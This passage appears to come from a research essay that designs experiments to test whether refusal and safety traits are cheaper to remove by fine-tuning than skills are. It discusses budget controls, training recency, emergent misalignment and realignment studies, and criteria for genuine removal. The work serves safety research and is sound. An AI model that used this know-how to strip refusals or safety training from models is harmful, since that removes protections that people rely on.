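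The distinction between suppressing and erasing a skill matters for $D$ because suppression may need only one change, such as making the model misidentify the type of question, while erasure could require changing everything that supports the skill. Removing refusals probably only suppresses them, so the fair comparison is with suppressing a skill. If the experimenter erased the skill but only suppressed the trait, $D$ would be large for a reason unrelated to safety.

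### What equal budgets leave unequal

A budget limits how much training may do. There are at least six quantities to equalise, and each leaves others free to vary:

| Equal budget | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | How far each parameter moves the weights |
| Examples | Length: 1,000 refusals might have 20,000 tokens, and 1,000 worked solutions 200,000 |
| Tokens | Variety: 20,000 tokens might hold 1,000 refusals or 100 solutions |
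| Steps | The size of each step, and whether training has finished |
| Update norm | Whether the update points in a useful direction |
| Divergence on unrelated text | How much of that text the behaviour ought to affect |

When answers differ in length, using equal numbers of examples gives the behaviour with longer answers more training tokens, but using equal numbers of tokens gives it fewer examples. The team can avoid this trade-off by writing answers of equal length. To remove the trait, it can reuse the prompts that installed it, with the answers the model gave before installation adjusted to the same length.

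Equal parameter counts also need care, because the learning rate affects adapters of different sizes differently. Kulkarni and colleagues handled this with a simple rule. In their version of TinyLoRA, every adapted weight matrix shares the same $u$ trained numbers, and Adam moves each number by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. The random $r \times r$ matrices that these numbers multiply each have a norm of about $r$ and are nearly at right angles to each other, so one step changes their weighted sum $R$ by about

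$$\lVert \Delta R\rVert_F \approx \eta\, r\sqrt{u}.$$

Setting the learning rate to $\eta = 10^{-3}/(r\sqrt{u})$ keeps the distance an adapter moves per step at about $10^{-3}$ for every size. With $r = 2$, the rate is 0.0005 for an adapter with one parameter and about 0.00003 for one with 256. If both used the same rate, the larger adapter would move 16 times as far per step, and the experimenter might mistake the effect of distance for an effect of dimension.

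The rule takes less compute than tuning each run separately, but a tuned run might do better. The rule also fixes the length of each step but not the final distance from the start. After 400 steps, the total update could be as large as 0.4 if every step pointed the same way, or close to zero if the steps cancelled out. A trait whose examples all push in one direction could therefore end up much further from the start than a skill whose examples push in opposing directions, so the experimenter should also measure the norm of the final update.

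Even updates with equal final norms can have different effects. Yang and colleagues showed this with the edit that stopped their model from looping, which had raised the landmark score from 0 to 28.3 of 128. They randomly shuffled the edit's changes within each of the two matrices it altered, which kept the norm and the individual numbers the same, but two shuffled versions scored 1 and 3. Shuffling is also a useful control for removal, because if a shuffled update of the same norm removes the skill equally well, the trained update has probably just damaged the model.

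Divergence on unrelated text measures that damage more directly. It is the average KL divergence between the starting model's predictions and the trained model's. For small updates it grows with the square of the update's norm, but it gives more weight to directions that the model's predictions are sensitive to. The text has to be unrelated to both behaviours. If it included ordinary conversation, changing a trait such as formality would use up the budget through the intended change itself, whereas learning a calendar skill would use hardly any of it.

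No experiment can equalise all six. Kulkarni and colleagues gave two training methods the same random subspace and nearly the same number of sampled answers, yet one method used only about 30% of the other's computation. They also found that 7% to 15% of the computed singular vectors changed sign between most pairs of graphics-card models. These sign changes alter the subspace without warning, so they computed the vectors once per seed and saved them. A team comparing a trait with a skill would need to do the same.

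The most practical choice is probably to equalise examples, tokens and steps when writing the data, set learning rates by update norm, and cap the divergence on unrelated text. The team can then vary the number of parameters to find each $d_{90}$. It should repeat the calculation with a cap on the final norm instead of the divergence. If $D$ changes sign, the result depends on the budget, so the team shouldn't attribute it to safety.

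### Recent training may be easier to undo

Developers usually train refusals late, after the model has learned arithmetic and much else in pretraining. If recent training is easier to undo, refusals will take little training to remove even if their content makes no difference. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that later training can erode general ability and instruction following as well as safety training, so the experiment needs to test whether they erode at different rates when their training histories match.

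*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* comes closest to a fair comparison of instilling and removing a single trait. The researchers misaligned three models by training them on narrow sets of bad answers, such as bad medical advice, and then realigned them with good answers. Both stages used rank-32 LoRA, 4,100 examples, one pass through the data and the same learning rate. When both stages covered the same subject and type of request, they also used the same prompts, so only the responses differed.

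Misalignment spread unevenly and was usually strongest on the type of request in the training data, such as tutoring or summarising. Most realignment runs brought misalignment close to zero whichever type of request they used. So with equal settings, restoring alignment was more reliable than breaking it, at least on prompts unlike the training data.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained misaligned models to match an aligned teacher's next-token probabilities. The average rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3 14B. When aligned Llama models were trained to match misaligned teachers, their rate reached only 39.9%, compared with 52.1% for the teachers. The two setups weren't fully equal, because the researchers filtered misaligned answers out of the training text only when the teacher was misaligned.

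They suggest that realignment may have been easier because the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment. If so, realignment undid a short, recent change and returned the model to a well-established state. The one-example repair of refusal has the same history, so it could equally count as installing a safety trait or removing a recent harmful one. The misalignment and realignment runs both used rank 32, so they don't show which of the two changes takes fewer dimensions.

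The same paper also tests a harmless trait whose training history is known. The researchers pretrained a small model on artificial sequences with two valid answers to each prompt. In one task, these were the first item that appears only once and the first item that repeats. They trained the model for 3,000 steps to prefer one kind of answer, then for 10 steps (160 examples) on the other kind, using one task in one of five domains. The model then gave the second kind of answer 84% to 93% of the time on that task in all five domains. Neither kind of answer is safer than the other, so a trait unrelated to safety can be reversed very quickly. However, 60% of the pretraining examples had used the second kind of answer, so the 10 steps may only have restored an earlier tendency.

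Harmless traits can also be easier to shift in one direction than the other. Adding a single activation direction to the small model cut its preferred answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the direction after the 10 steps of reversed training raised them only from 55% to 64%. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) reports that later preference training shortened overlong answers more clearly than it brought overly brief ones back to a stable middle length. Researchers would therefore need to compare an asymmetry in refusal with asymmetries like these before calling it specific to safety.

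Recency is hard to separate from the amount and kind of training. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), continued pretraining uses trillions of tokens, instruction training millions of samples, and preference training thousands of examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3 32B, one with an extra stage of training before alignment fine-tuning. After both received the same unrelated training, the behaviour had eroded much less in the version with the extra stage. This result comes from a single run, and either the earlier timing of the extra stage or the additional training it provided might have protected the behaviour. Recency may still deserve treatment as a separate variable, because *Fresh in memory* (2025) finds that a model's activations linearly encode how recently it trained on something.

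The simplest control is to install the harmless trait and the skill in the same run, from mixed data, and then remove each from a separate copy of the model. Both behaviours then have the same age and the same number of training steps. To measure the effect of recency itself, the team can install them one after the other and try both orders. Suppose it finds these removal costs, which are again invented:

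| Order | Remove trait | Remove skill | Skill ÷ trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill first, then trait | 50 | 600 | 12 |
| Trait first, then skill | 150 | 200 | 1.3 |

Each behaviour requires three times the budget to remove when it is the older one. At equal age, removing the skill requires four times the budget of removing the trait (200 against 50 when newer, 600 against 150 when older). A team that tried only the first order, the usual one in safety training, would report a ratio of 12 (600 against 50).

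This calculation assumes that installing the second behaviour leaves the first intact. That may not hold, since the distance skill collapsed in Yang and colleagues' models, so the team has to test the first behaviour again before starting to remove it. Adding some examples of the first behaviour to the second stage would protect it, but would also mean that it was trained more recently.

### What counts as removal

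Making a model fail is easier than making it succeed, so $d_{90}$ for removal could be meaningless without further conditions. Pushing the weights far enough in one random direction will make almost any model produce nonsense, and the model will then lose its skill and also stop refusing. If that counted as removal, $d_{90}$ would be 1 for everything.

Scores designed to measure removal can hide differences that matter. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 models stop revealing facts about ten famous people, such as Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. They compared four rewards, after a short stage of supervised training that taught the models to talk about a broader topic instead. A separate judge model then rated answers to held-out questions. These are the median results for the three-billion-weight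 model:

| What earned the reward | Useful on the broader topic | Revealed facts about the person | Refused or avoided the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding listed words | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Avoiding listed words without refusing | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Useful answers that reveal nothing | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusing | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The columns overlap because an answer that changes the subject can be useful and still avoid the question.

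All four rewards lowered the model's score for retained knowledge on the standard benchmark. The median fall was similar for avoiding words without refusing (0.217) and for refusing (0.261), but the model trained to avoid words still revealed facts in nearly half its answers, while the model trained to refuse refused everything. If an experimenter used the benchmark score to find $d_{90}$, the result might reflect learning to refuse rather than forgetting.

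A model can score zero even when its skill is intact. As a control, Yang and colleagues trained an adapter on answers that were each shifted to the next label, so that "ahead" became "right", for example. It answered 0 of 128 landmark questions and 0 of 200 StepGame questions correctly. But its answers matched the shifted labels on 128 and 197 of them, respectively, so it was solving the problems and then giving the wrong label.

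Removal should therefore have to pass three tests. First, the behaviour must be gone on held-out prompts with new topics and wording, and in many sampled answers to each. Balbastre and colleagues used only the most likely answer and warn that sampling could still bring out the facts. Second, the model must keep its other abilities, answer in the requested format and stay within the cap on divergence. Third, if the trait was declining food questions, for example, the model should go back to answering them properly.

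The last test is relearning. The experimenter retrains the model on examples of the removed behaviour and counts how many it needs before the behaviour returns. The experimenter also trains a copy that never had the behaviour, but is otherwise the same, to measure how many examples it takes to learn the behaviour from scratch. If the copy needs 1,000 examples and the model needs 20, most of what supported the behaviour was still there. If both need about 1,000, the removal was much more thorough, although some other method might still recover the behaviour.

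It is best to retrain the model on one part of the behaviour and test it on another. Yang and colleagues' distance tasks would suit this well. The experimenter could retrain an adapted model on a few map questions and test it on the products, which need the same arithmetic but have no spatial wording. If the product score returned to about 118 of 128, suppression would be the better explanation, because a few map questions could hardly have taught the whole skill.

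Installation needs to be defined just as carefully. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) compares two ways of installing the same skill, one with 3.3% as many trainable parameters as the other. Their overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. The smaller version was slightly better on problems up to depth 11, three levels beyond its training, but the larger one was clearly better at depths 12 to 14. The number of trainable parameters needed to install a skill can therefore depend on how far the test goes beyond the training problems. The removal test has to cover the same range, or $D$ might compare installing a broad skill with removing only a narrow part of it.
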